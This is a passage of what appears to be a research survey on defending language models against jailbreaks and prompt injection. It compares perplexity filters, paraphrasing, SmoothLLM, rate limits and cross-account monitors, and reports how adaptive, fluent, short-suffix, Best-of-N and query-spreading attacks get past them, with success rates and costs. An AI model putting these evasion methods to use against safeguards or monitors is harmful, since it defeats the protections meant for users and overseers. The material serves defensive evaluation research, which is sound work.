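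Even GCG's suffixes carry some meaning. Ji and colleagues had Vicuna paraphrase 100 GCG prompts. In 83 of them, the suffix became a recognizable request, such as to answer in a particular format, in computer code or in a cheerful tone. In the other 17, it disappeared. People shown a model's reply and two paraphrased prompts picked the prompt that produced the reply 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Paraphrasing therefore preserved some of the suffixes' meaning, although the static results suggest that this was usually not enough to jailbreak the model.

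### Fluent attacks

Fluent text is an even more direct problem for perplexity filters, because a harmful request doesn't have to be hard to predict. In the audit by Pratap and colleagues, a perplexity filter never fired in 3,000 trials with fluent jailbreaks. By contrast, nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000 in an earlier measurement that they cite.

*Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) pooled jailbreak prompts from GCG and three fluent methods, including AutoDAN, which evolves handwritten jailbreaks by a kind of artificial selection. It then removed the 20% of prompts with the highest perplexity. Only 213 GCG prompts remained, 61 of them successful. About 1,040 prompts remained from each of the other methods, over 400 of them successful.

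A perplexity filter is stricter when it checks short windows of a prompt as well as the whole. *LatentBreak* (2025) describes a filter that flags a prompt if any ten-token stretch is too improbable, with a threshold that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless prompts. The filter reduced several attacks, including GCG and AutoDAN, to near-zero success, but an attack that rewords the request while keeping its meaning retained substantial success on every open model tested. A filter can therefore have a low false positive rate if it only has to catch improbable strings.

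Prompt injection shows the same split. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a perplexity filter worked extremely well against a search that produces unreadable text but poorly against one that produces readable text. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) adapted optimized strings to each defense. This raised their success rate from 24% to 76% against a perplexity filter on an agent using Vicuna-7B, and from 8% to 54% against paraphrasing on one using Llama-3-8B. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) found that rewording a user's question gave little protection against injections in the documents a system looks up to answer it. The malicious documents had higher perplexity than clean ones, but a very simple adaptation removed the difference.

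These attacks start from readable text, which is mostly how they avoid the weakness that Jain and colleagues identified. Gradient-based search has also improved. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that adjusts its target and suffix length as it searches. On Llama-3-8B, it needed an average of about three added tokens, where older methods used 20. The table gives success rates on that model, with every method limited to 300 optimization steps.

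| Attack | No defense | Perplexity filter | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 42% | 0% | 12% |
| COLD-Attack | 35% | 26% | 4% |
| Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack | 100% | 87% | 98% |

COLD-Attack, an older method, includes a reward for fluency, and most of its successes got past the filter. Almost none survived a paraphrase, so an attack can be fluent and still depend on its exact wording. The newest attack got past both defenses, using suffixes that are short, ordinary phrases and keep their meaning when reworded. Xiu and colleagues judged success with their own scoring system, so these rates are not directly comparable with those of Jain and colleagues, but the gap between the methods is too large for the difference in scoring to matter much. The newest attack also took less computation than GCG, running the whole test set in 3.7 hours instead of 16.1.

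The defender can't lower the perplexity threshold to catch fluent attacks without also blocking ordinary prompts, because both fall in the same range. Existing thresholds already flag some harmless prompts. *Lessons from Defending Gemini* warns that code, web addresses and mathematics can have high perplexity without being malicious. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), a perplexity filter wrongly flagged 12% of ordinary prompts, compared with 2% for LlamaGuard, a model trained to recognize harmful content.

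## SmoothLLM and random character changes

SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues published in October 2023, is a cruder defense than paraphrasing. It changes random characters in several copies of the prompt, runs the model on each copy, and returns a response that agrees with the majority. The changes usually stop a GCG suffix from working but leave an ordinary request readable.

SmoothLLM also comes with a certificate based on an explicit, numerical assumption about how fragile attacks are. Researchers can therefore measure whether the assumption holds and calculate how the guarantee changes when it doesn't.

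### Copies, changes and a vote

SmoothLLM needs no retraining and no access to the model's weights. The defender chooses the number of copies N, the percentage q of characters to change, and one of three kinds of change:

- *Insert* adds a random character after each chosen character.
- *Swap* replaces each chosen character with a random one. (Despite the name, no two characters trade places.)
- *Patch* replaces an unbroken run of characters with random ones.

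At q = 10%, the 20-character question "How do plants drink?" might become "How do plaxnts dr9ink?" with insertions, "Hoq do plants dr%nk?" with swaps, or "How do p$7nts drink?" with a patch. The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt, because the defender doesn't know where an attack string is or whether there is one.

The model answers every copy, which gives responses R₁, …, R_N. A judge function J labels each response 1 if it counts as a jailbreak and 0 if it doesn't. The vote is

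V = 1 if (1/N) Σⱼ J(Rⱼ) > γ, and V = 0 otherwise

where the threshold γ is normally one half. The system then picks at random one of the responses with J(Rⱼ) = V and returns it. A tie goes to the defender, because the share of jailbroken copies has to exceed γ. With two copies, an attack has to work on both.

For GCG attacks, the judge J only checks for phrases typical of refusals, such as "I cannot" and "I apologize", and counts any response without one of them as a jailbreak, even a helpful answer about plants. J therefore can't tell harmful responses from harmless ones, which is why the defense needs the copies instead of simply blocking what J flags. The user gets the kind of response that most copies get, which is an answer for an ordinary prompt and a refusal for an attacked prompt if the changes have broken the attack. All the protection comes from refusals that the model learned in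 training, and the random changes only give those refusals another chance to appear.

### Results on suffixes and on fluent prompts

Robey and colleagues tested SmoothLLM on Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Without a defense, GCG suffixes succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and about 51% of the time on Llama 2. With swaps and more than six copies, the rate fell below 1% on both. Even two copies reduced it a great deal, as the table shows for q = 10%.

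| Model | No defense | Insert | Swap | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 98.0% | 19.1% | 13.9% | 39.8% |
| Llama 2 | 52.0% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 11.0% |

Patches did worst, partly because a patch changes a single run of characters, which can miss the suffix. The average attacked prompt for Vicuna had 179 characters, and the suffix was the last 106, so about a third of patches fell entirely within the request.

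For their main comparison, Robey and colleagues tried several values of N and q and reported the best combination for each model. This makes the defense look a little better than it is, but it can't explain a drop from 98% to below 1%.

With few copies, changing more characters sometimes raised the measured attack success rate. At q = 20%, the model often replied that the prompt was a jumble of unrelated words and symbols. These replies contained none of the listed refusal phrases, so the judge counted them as jailbreaks. This error can be large. In one test on Llama 2 with 20% swaps, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024, *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses*) measured an attack success rate of 90% using a similar list of phrases, but 4% using a model trained to recognize harmful content.

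Robey and colleagues also compared SmoothLLM, using ten copies and q = 5%, with a perplexity filter on ready-made GCG attacks and fluent PAIR attacks from a standard benchmark. The table gives attack success rates.

| Attack | Defense | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | None | 58% | 2% | 34% | 1% |
| GCG | Perplexity filter | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| GCG | SmoothLLM | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
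| PAIR | None | 82% | 4% | 76% | 50% |
| PAIR | Perplexity filter | 81% | 4% | 15% | 43% |
| PAIR | SmoothLLM | 47% | 1% | 12% | 25% |

The filter did as well as SmoothLLM against GCG. SmoothLLM did better against PAIR, cutting the average success rate from 53% to 21%, while the filter cut it only to 36%. But even with SmoothLLM, nearly half the PAIR prompts still worked on Vicuna, and a quarter worked on GPT-4.

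The PAIR figures are also harder to interpret than the GCG figures, because J in the PAIR experiment was a classifier trained to recognize harmful content. SmoothLLM's definition uses the same J for the vote and for scoring the attack. If the experiment did too, a system that checked one response and refused whenever J was 1 would have cut the attack success rate to 0% on every model. The improvement on PAIR may therefore be due as much to the classifier as to the random changes.

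### What ordinary users lose

Robey and colleagues used three question-answering tests to measure the effect on ordinary prompts. PIQA has two-choice questions about everyday physical tasks, OpenBookQA has four-choice questions about elementary science, and ToxiGen requires the model to classify statements as toxic or not. The table gives accuracy with 20 copies, next to the accuracy expected from guessing.

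| Test and model | No defense | 2% swap | 2% patch | 5% swap | 5% patch | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA, Llama 2 | 76.7% | 69.2% | 72.6% | 64.3% | 70.3% | 50% |
| PIQA, Vicuna | 77.4% | 70.7% | 73.2% | 66.1% | 71.9% | 50% |
| OpenBookQA, Llama 2 | 33.8% | 32.2% | 31.6% | 24.8% | 25.6% | 25% |
| OpenBookQA, Vicuna | 33.1% | 30.6% | 31.4% | 23.2% | 25.8% | 25% |
| ToxiGen, Llama 2 | 51.6% | 49.9% | 50.5% | 46.5% | 49.3% | 50% |
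| ToxiGen, Vicuna | 52.9% | 49.9% | 50.0% | 48.8% | 49.4% | 50% |

SmoothLLM calls the loss of accuracy modest, and describes accuracy with and without the defense as particularly close on OpenBookQA and ToxiGen. This is generous, because the undefended models were barely better than guessing on ToxiGen and had almost no margin to lose. On OpenBookQA they were eight or nine points better than guessing, and changing 5% of characters removed essentially all of that margin. PIQA is the most informative test because the models start well above chance, and swapping 5% of characters removed nearly half of Llama 2's margin over guessing.

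Swaps disrupted attacks more than patches did, but they also did more damage to ordinary questions. Gao and colleagues described the same conflict for image transformations. Using more copies recovered some of the lost accuracy. With 5% swaps, Llama 2 scored 55.1% on PIQA with two copies and 64.3% with twenty. On a test of following explicit instructions, performance fell roughly linearly as q rose. Robey and colleagues consider the loss manageable up to about q = 5%, half the 10% rate used in the earlier two-copy test.

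They also propose a variant meant to avoid the loss. It sets γ to (N − 1)/N, so an attack wins the vote only if it works on every copy. If V is 0, the system answers the original prompt. They report that this variant matched the undefended model on the instruction-following test and held GCG's success rate to 2% or less.

As described, though, the variant can't protect the model, because V is also 0 when the random changes break an attack, and the system would pass the intact attack to the model. The low success rates presumably come from scoring the vote instead of the response the user receives, or from code that differs from the description.

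### The certificate

SmoothLLM's certificate applies to suffixes that are k-unstable. Let G be the harmful request, S the suffix that the attacker found, and S′ an altered suffix of the same length. S is k-unstable if

J(LLM([G; S′])) = 0 exactly when d(S, S′) ≥ k

where d counts the positions at which the two suffixes differ. The attack always works after fewer than k changes and never works after k or more.

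Given that assumption, the rest is counting. Suppose the prompt has m characters, m_S of them in the suffix, and the defender swaps M characters chosen at random. The probability that exactly i of those fall in the suffix is

Pr[X = i] = C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M)

where C(a, b) is again the number of ways to choose b items from a. (Robey and colleagues' published formula has C(M, i) as its first factor, which is a misprint.) A random replacement is sometimes identical to the original character, with probability 1/v for an alphabet of v characters. The probability that the attack fails on one copy is therefore

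α = Σ_{i ≥ k} Pr[X = i] · Pr[ at least k of i replacements differ from the original ]

and the defense succeeds if the attack fails on at least half of the copies:

defense probability = Σ_{t ≥ N/2} C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ

The average attacked prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, about 95 of them in the suffix. At q = 10%, the defender changes 16 characters, and on average nine of them are in the suffix. With ten copies and an alphabet of 100 characters, the formulas give the following.

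| k | Attack fails on one copy (α) | Defense probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 78% | 99% |
| 10 | 39% | 34% |
| 12 | 9% | 0.1% |

If an attack tolerates four more changed characters, the probability that the defense succeeds falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. Robey and colleagues plotted this probability for k = 2, 5 and 8, so at these settings their plots end just before the drop.

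The vote makes the collapse this steep. Once k reaches 10 here, the attack survives on more than half of the copies, so additional copies help the attacker. At k = 12, a single corrupted copy would stop the attack 9% of the time, while a vote over ten copies stops it 0.1% of the time.

The defender can respond by changing more characters. At q = 15%, the defense probability for k = 12 is back above 99%. But every increase in q worsens the answers ordinary users get, and the attacker can raise k again.

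Attackers can influence the numbers in the formula in at least two ways. They can search for suffixes that survive more character changes. GCG's search doesn't favor a high k, so the values measured on its output don't indicate how high k could go. Attackers can also use a shorter suffix, which fewer of the random changes will hit. If the same request carries a ten-character suffix, the defender changes eight characters in the whole prompt, and about one lands in the suffix. Even if two changes are enough to break the suffix, the defense probability is only 7%. The Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack showed that short suffixes are realistic.

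The formula also ignores changes to the request itself, which could help either the defender or the attacker. They may garble the request enough to confuse the model, or only enough to get it past the model's safety training, as Jain and colleagues saw when they split the tokens of plain harmful requests.

Unlike the certificate for Gaussian noise on images, SmoothLLM's certificate relies on an assumption about the attack suffix. The calculation is correct for suffixes that meet this assumption, but someone still has to show that real suffixes do.

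### How quickly real attacks decay

*Towards Realistic Guarantees*, from November 2025, checks this directly. It describes GCG and PAIR attacks for 500 harmful requests on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, and measurements of how often the attacks still worked after k characters had changed. Success did not drop to zero at any particular k. It fell quickly at first and then leveled off, and the following curve fitted well in every combination of model, attack and type of change:

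success rate after k changes ≈ a · e^(−bk) + c

For GCG on Llama 2 with swaps, a is 0.292, b is 0.376 and c is 0.013. The predicted success rate is 15% after two changes, 5.8% after five and 2.0% after ten, and it never goes below 1.3%.

One explanation is that a suffix depends on a few critical characters. If each random change has probability p of hitting one, the chance that the attack survives k changes is (1 − p)ᵏ, which decays exponentially with b = −ln(1 − p). If b is 0.376, p is about 31%.

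By this curve, the original certificate is too pessimistic about unadapted GCG suffixes after nine changes, the average in the worked example. The measured success rate is then about 2%, whereas a k of 8 implies that 22% of copies remain jailbroken. The certificate is too optimistic about larger numbers of changes, because a strict k implies that enough changes always stop the attack, but the measured success rate levels off above zero. Some of that remaining success may be judging error of the kind that Robey and colleagues found at high q.

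The fits are rough for small k. With patches instead of swaps, the curve for GCG on Llama 2 is 0.165 · e^(−0.112k) + 0.043. At k = 0, nothing has changed, so both curves should give the original attack's success rate, but the swap curve gives 31% and the patch curve gives 21%.

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* proposes replacing k-instability with a weaker condition. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if

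Pr[ the copy is jailbroken | at least k suffix characters changed ] ≤ ε

Setting ε to zero removes any chance of success after k changes, as in the original definition. The probability that the attack fails on one copy is then at least

α ≥ (1 − ε) · Σ_{i ≥ k} Pr[X = i]

apart from a small correction for replacements that match the original character. The bound counts every copy with fewer than k changes as a loss for the defender, although many of those would also stop the attack. A tighter version uses the fitted curve for them.

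The paper gives the example of an organization that wants a 95% defense probability for Llama 2 and accepts ε = 0.05. The fitted curve falls below 5% at k = 6. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix and q = 10%, the simple bound gives α of about 93%. The paper recommends ten copies, for which the voting formula gives a defense probability above 99.99%.

That figure is right only if every suffix survives about equally often. The 5% comes from a curve fitted to an average over many suffixes, whose individual survival rates may vary widely. Suppose that 90.5% of suffixes never survive a random change, while the other 9.5% survive on three quarters of the copies. The average survival rate is then about 7%, as in the example. But the suffixes in the second group win a ten-copy vote 92% of the time, so almost 9% of all attacks succeed and the organization misses its target.

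The smooth curve doesn't show which case is closer to the truth. Even if each suffix failed abruptly at its own k, as Robey and colleagues assumed, the average over suffixes with different values of k would still decline gradually. The distinction matters because an attacker can pick the sturdy suffixes out of a mixture, as with Tabacof and Valle's adversarial images. Telling the cases apart would require corrupting each suffix many times and reporting the full distribution of survival rates.

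The paper assumes a non-adaptive attacker, who can't see the random seeds or adjust the suffix while SmoothLLM is processing its N copies. These limits are reasonable for an outsider, but they don't stop an attacker from preparing for random changes beforehand. The measured values of ε come from standard GCG and PAIR attacks, so they don't apply to an attacker who prepares this way. The paper recommends refitting the curve for each model and type of attack. PAIR already needs different values from GCG, because its success generally falls more slowly and levels off higher.

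### Attacks that can withstand the changes

SmoothLLM has held up against suffixes that attackers made without it in mind. Robey and colleagues also report success rates near zero for two newer suffix methods, one based on random search and one that trains a model to write suffixes. They also tried suffixes optimized on Vicuna or Llama 2 on five commercial models of the time. Without the defense, the Vicuna suffixes worked 28.7% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 24.9% of the time on Google's PaLM 2. With SmoothLLM, the rate was below 1% on all five models. Attackers who reuse a published suffix, or run GCG on an open model without adapting it to the defense, will mostly fail.

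The evidence on adaptive attackers is less favorable. Robey and colleagues did test one. They first proved that SmoothLLM is not differentiable and concluded that GCG cannot attack it directly. After the image defenses that relied on obfuscated gradients, that is a reason to look for another search method, and they did look. They began with the text version of expectation over transformation (EOT), which minimizes the average loss over randomly corrupted copies:

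(1/N) Σⱼ L([G′ⱼ; S′ⱼ], T)

Here T is the reply the attacker wants, L is GCG's loss, and G′ⱼ and S′ⱼ are the corrupted request and suffix in copy j. The copies' gradients can't be averaged because changing a character also changes how the text splits into tokens, so the copies have different numbers of tokens and their gradients have different sizes.

They therefore optimized against a substitute for SmoothLLM that replaces random tokens of the suffix instead of random characters and leaves the request unchanged. They then tested the finished suffixes on SmoothLLM itself, using ten copies of the prompt. The suffixes did no better than suffixes optimized against the undefended model.

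This is weak evidence about SmoothLLM, because the attack was aimed at a different system. Replacing one token with another is not much like a typo, which often breaks a token into several unfamiliar pieces. Athalye and colleagues' attacks on image defenses also failed or became much weaker when a stand-in fully replaced the defense. The mismatch in token counts affects only the gradients GCG uses to shortlist replacements. An attacker can still choose among the shortlisted replacements by averaging the loss over copies with real character changes, whatever their length. Robey and colleagues don't report such a test, though they suggest that future attacks could build randomness into the search.

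Zheng and colleagues averaged in this way, using a search that needs no gradients. Their attack puts examples of answered harmful requests in the prompt and chooses the combination with the lowest average loss over several randomly changed copies. With eight examples, it succeeded at least 80% of the time on Llama-2-7B-Chat against all three kinds of change, at every rate from 5% to 20%.

It is unclear how much of that is due to the averaging. At a rate of 20%, eight examples picked without a search succeeded 50% of the time against insertions, 70% against swaps and 44% against patches. The search raised these figures to 88%, 90% and 86%, but Zheng and colleagues did not compare it with a search that ignored the random changes. Much of the attack's robustness probably comes from repetition, since a few typos in each of eight long examples leave the overall pattern intact.

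Other attacks withstand the character changes without being adapted to them, because they work through the meaning of the prompt. In *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2025) search for short, fluent additions to the prompt that lead to any reply with the harmful meaning, rather than a reply that opens with one fixed phrase. They report the success rates in the table without giving the number of copies or the share of characters changed.

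| Attack | No defense | Swap | Insert | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 76% | 48% | 62% | 52% |
| AutoDAN | 90% | 56% | 78% | 74% |
| Lian and colleagues' attack | 92% | 100% | 96% | 100% |

Random changes thus still stop a fair share of the older fluent attacks, roughly as Robey and colleagues found for PAIR on Vicuna, but they did nothing to stop the newer attack. In a separate count on ten models, the newer attack's successful additions averaged fewer than three tokens, so most random changes would miss them.

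The newer attack did slightly better with the defense than without it, and Zheng and colleagues' results show the same effect more clearly. Their eight unsearched examples succeeded 38% of the time on the undefended model, and more often against each of the three kinds of change when 20% of characters were changed. Lian and colleagues suggest that corrupted prompts may fall outside the range of text on which the model learned to refuse. If so, refusals can be fragile too, and a defense that corrupts prompts can lose some of the refusals it depends on.

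## Cost and repeated attempts

Even if sturdy attacks exist, finding them may take more computation than they are worth. Robey and colleagues make this argument for SmoothLLM, which takes a vote over a model's responses to randomly altered copies of a prompt. GCG uses about 256,000 queries to produce one suffix, while SmoothLLM typically uses at most 20 to answer a prompt. They call the defense five to six orders of magnitude more efficient than the attack, and conclude that "the bulk of the computational burden falls on the attacker."

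By their own figures, the gap is closer to four or five orders of magnitude, since 256,000 is 12,800 times 20 and 128,000 times 2. The comparison is also between a search the attacker runs once and extra model calls the defender makes for every prompt from every user. With ten copies of each prompt, the defender makes nine extra calls per prompt and passes 256,000 after about 28,400 prompts, far fewer than a popular chatbot gets in a day.

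### When cost protects a system

Athalye and colleagues reject artificial limits on an attacker's computing power, such as a cap of a few thousand search steps. They write that robustness has not increased if attacking one defense takes a second and attacking an equally robust one takes ten. Nasr and colleagues accept a defense that relies on the attack needing too much computation if breaking it takes about as much as breaking a cipher, but not if a few days of GPU time is enough.

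A cipher with a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, whereas 256,000 is only about 2¹⁸. Adding one bit to the key doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none for the defender. SmoothLLM has no known setting that works like this. Extra copies increase the compute an attacker needs to test each candidate suffix, but they increase the compute for every ordinary prompt in the same proportion.

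Athalye and colleagues are right about measuring robustness, because a slow search is weak evidence about whether attacks exist. Robey and colleagues have a point about deterrence, since few people will use days of computing to find an attack that is worth little to them. Deterrence weakens when the attacker can reuse the result, because a search that costs C costs only C/n per use if the attack works n times.

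*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports the cost of an automated attack on two deployed safeguards, as they stood in November 2025. The queries cost $330 for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations with Claude for biological misuse, and $210 for the classifier that screens prompts to GPT-5. The searches took 660,000 and 800,000 queries, more than GCG's 256,000, but each query cost at most a twentieth of a cent. The resulting attacks also worked on questions that the search had not used, so the cost can be spread over many questions. For 1,000 questions, $330 is 33 cents each.

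The full cost of the attack was higher, because Davies and colleagues spent months developing the method and used a jailbreak written by a person to get past the models' own refusals. That effort still deters casual attackers, and Davies and colleagues note that Constitutional Classifiers is meant to resist less skilled ones. A well-funded group could develop the method once and use it many times. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that the attack got 92–100% of harmful biology prompts past the classifier on three Claude models, while the models lost less than 5% of their capability.

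Better methods also make searches cheaper, as the Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack showed. Cheaper hardware has the same effect. If the price of computing halved every two years, a $10,000 search would cost about $310 after ten years. A defender who relies on attacks being expensive therefore has to keep re-estimating their cost.

### Repeating a fragile attack

An attacker may not need a sturdy attack at all. Suppose that an attack survives the defender's random changes with probability p, and that the defender draws new changes each time. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

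probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 500. A defense that stops 99% of attempts may therefore give little protection when failed attempts cost the attacker almost nothing.

Voting can help a lot here if the attack survives on fewer than half of the copies. The table shows an attack that survives on 20% of copies but has to work on more than half of them to succeed.

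| Copies per prompt | Success in one attempt | In 100 attempts | In 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.64% | 47% | 96% |
| 20 | 0.06% | 5% | 25% |

With 20 copies for each of those 500 attempts, the defender makes 10,000 model calls, so in this case the defender does most of the computing.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. If the system always treats the same input the same way, repeating a failed input achieves nothing. Attempts also stop being independent if the provider reacts to early failures, for example by closing the attacker's account.

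A third problem arises when p is an average over many requests. If every request has a 1% chance per attempt, 63% of them succeed within 100 attempts. If one request in a hundred always works and the others never do, the average is still 1%, but only 1% of requests succeed, however many attempts are made. Putting an average p into the formula therefore gives an upper limit on the share of requests that succeed.

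The attacker also needs to be able to try again and to tell whether an attempt worked. Someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot can read each reply and try again, but someone who plants a prompt injection in an email may get only one attempt and never learn the result.

### Randomized defenses against persistent attackers

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) apply this reasoning to image classifiers. Their attacker keeps submitting the same image until the classifier gets it wrong. They call the resulting weakness the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in.

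If a randomized classifier labels an image correctly with probability p, it is right N times in a row with probability pᴺ. If the defender instead draws the noise once and keeps it, the classifier gives the same answer every time, and that answer is right with probability p. Since pᴺ is never larger than p, fixing the noise can only help against repeated attempts, on average over possible choices of noise. An unlucky choice can still leave a particular image permanently misclassified.

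Lucas and colleagues tested this on randomized smoothing with CIFAR-10 images. The version with fresh noise became less accurate as the attacker made more attempts, while the fixed version's accuracy stayed the same. This held even with 100 noisy copies per vote, the number used in the original method.

Lucas and colleagues also checked whether fixing the noise makes a defense easier to attack by gradient search. Smoothing was about as robust with fixed noise as with random noise once each vote used five or more copies. DiffPure, the diffusion purifier, did worse with fixed noise: its accuracy under attack was 67% with one noise pattern, 83% when it alternated between two, and 88% with fresh noise. They infer that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the denoising. The 88% is probably too high, because Lee and Kim later used better gradients to cut the randomized version's accuracy much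 further. Part of the apparent benefit of fresh noise may have come from disrupting a weak attack.

### Best-of-N jailbreaking

Attackers can supply the randomness themselves. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made small random changes to how harmful requests were written and submitted new versions until one worked. With up to 10,000 versions of each of 159 requests, they succeeded on 89% with GPT-4o and 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both leading models at the time. A single unaltered request to Claude succeeded 0.6% of the time. With only 100 versions, the success rate was 41% on Claude and 50% on GPT-4o, and the GPT-4o run cost $9.

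The successful prompts were fragile. When Hughes and colleagues sent text prompts that had worked once again, the prompts succeeded only about 30% of the time. But refusals can be fragile too, and an attacker who makes repeated attempts needs only one to succeed.

Random changes to the input mattered more than randomness in the model's replies. Sending 500 altered versions of a request succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as sending the original 500 times. Removing most of the randomness from the model's replies lowered the attack's success rate by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points, depending on the model, but did not stop the attack on any of them.

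Over several orders of magnitude, success approximately followed a power law:

−ln(success rate) ≈ a · N⁻ᵇ

where a and b depend on the model. The two figures for Claude correspond to b of about 0.28, which means that ten times as many attempts roughly halve the left side. Using only the first 1,000 attempts, Hughes and colleagues predicted text results at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

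The power law is surprising, because the repeated-attempts formula implies that failure on any one request falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed the exponential fall for individual requests and traced the power law to averaging over requests of different difficulty. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, for instance, the share of requests still unbroken after n attempts is

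∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

This falls much more slowly than an exponential, because a few requests with tiny values of p account for nearly all the remaining failures. More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the failure rate falls as n⁻ᵇ when the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹. Llama 3 8B had no such group of very hard requests, and the attack's failure rate on it fell faster than any power law.

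*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) found that even the average does not follow a clean power law. In tests on open models with three to nine billion parameters, the exponent drifted as the number of attempts grew. Biroli's model separates the number of altered prompts from the number of replies sampled for each, and it predicted results at 10,000 prompts from data on at most 100. In this model the exponent slowly rises, so a power law fitted to a short test would underestimate the success rate of a long attack. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were in fact too low for the models on which the attack eventually succeeded most often.

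Repetition also magnifies scoring errors. If a judge wrongly labels one harmless reply in 1,000 as a jailbreak, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 failed attempts. Hughes and colleagues therefore manually checked every reply their judge flagged.

### Rate limits and account bans

The simplest response to repeated attempts is to limit their number. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day per account, the 660,000 queries made against Constitutional Classifiers would take one account almost two years, or 100 accounts about a week. This limit would not stop a Best-of-N attack with 100 versions of a prompt, which one account could send in a day.

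Providers ban accounts for failed attempts as well as for high query volume. Davies and colleagues ran their search on accounts that were exempt from bans, and it set off many flags. They expect that ordinary accounts would probably have been banned. Their prices therefore don't include the cost of replacing accounts, which could be much larger than $330. If half of the 660,000 queries had been flagged and the provider had banned each account after 100 flags, the attacker would have needed 3,300 accounts.

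No comparable experiment shows how well bans work against attackers who prepare for them. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out that an early image defense, which looked for similar queries from one account, fails against an attacker with several accounts. It adds that a harmless series of similar images, such as security camera stills, can trigger this kind of detector.

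### Detection across queries

A provider can instead look for related queries across all its users. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that groups similar conversations as they arrive and asks a language model to review suspicious groups. It targets cyberattacks split into harmless-looking tasks across many accounts, and it caught these about 30% earlier than a monitor that checks one conversation at a time. It added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. During two months of testing by people who knew how it worked, it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same attack across accounts. Its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew.

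*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this monitor against automated searches. The attackers saw only whether the system blocked each query. The table shows what share of 35 harmful requests got through.

| Attack | Each query judged alone | With grouping | With grouping, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
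| Davies and colleagues' attack | 77% | 0% | 97–100% |
| PAIR | 80% | 9% | 100% |

Grouping also stopped a Best-of-N attack. Unmodified searches send many similar queries, which fall into a few groups that the monitor soon blocks. One adaptation spread the queries over many small groups, and another misled the model that reviews the groups. Spreading the queries still worked at least 89% of the time when the attacker had to guess how the defender measured similarity. The existing searches happened to send similar queries, much as suffixes were fragile when nobody had optimized them to survive changes.

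Grouping queries also causes more harmless ones to be blocked. The monitor blocked 3.5% of harmless queries, ten times as many as the classifier that judged each query alone. In a third attack, the attacker deliberately raised that share by 5.2 percentage points with 250 queries, 0.1% of all traffic. Sabolić and colleagues used general-purpose models with written instructions, so a monitor trained for the task might do better on both counts. They recount a similar history for image defenses. Researchers proposed detection within one account in 2019 and extended it to all users in 2022, and an adaptive attack broke both designs in 2023.

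### Fixing the randomness for each input

Fixing the noise for each input requires no monitoring. The defender can use one noise pattern for every input, as Lucas and colleagues did, or compute the pattern from the input and a secret key. Either way, sending exactly the same input again gives the same result.

Fixing the noise prevents little beyond exact repetition, because an attacker can change the input slightly. With keyed noise, changing one character produces a new draw, so the repeated-attempts formula applies again to the altered versions. Using a single noise pattern for all inputs avoids that, but an attacker who learns the pattern can optimize against it. In either case, the attacker can still look for versions of a request that the model itself fails to refuse, as Best-of-N does.

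### Attackers who work offline

None of these measures works against an attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computers. No provider can count the queries or close an account, and the attacker can run the model without SmoothLLM. The attacker is then limited only by computing power and skill.

Attackers can also search for attacks offline and then use them on a commercial system, which receives only the final attempts. SmoothLLM did well against suffixes transferred in this way, but an attacker can prepare many of them. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of working on a given request, trying 200 of them once each would give a 63% chance of at least one success. Fixed noise would not prevent this, because every input is different, and 200 queries may be too few to reach a rate limit. Detection across queries is more likely to work, since all 200 contain the same request,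 unless the attacker has also prepared for it.

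## What the record implies for testing language-model safeguards

Most of the defenses described so far looked strong until someone other than their designers attacked them. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported attacks on twelve language-model defenses, in a paper that has since appeared at USENIX Security 2026. To show that the usual evaluations mislead, they picked the attack method that seemed most likely to work against each defense.

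### Twelve defenses and four methods of attack

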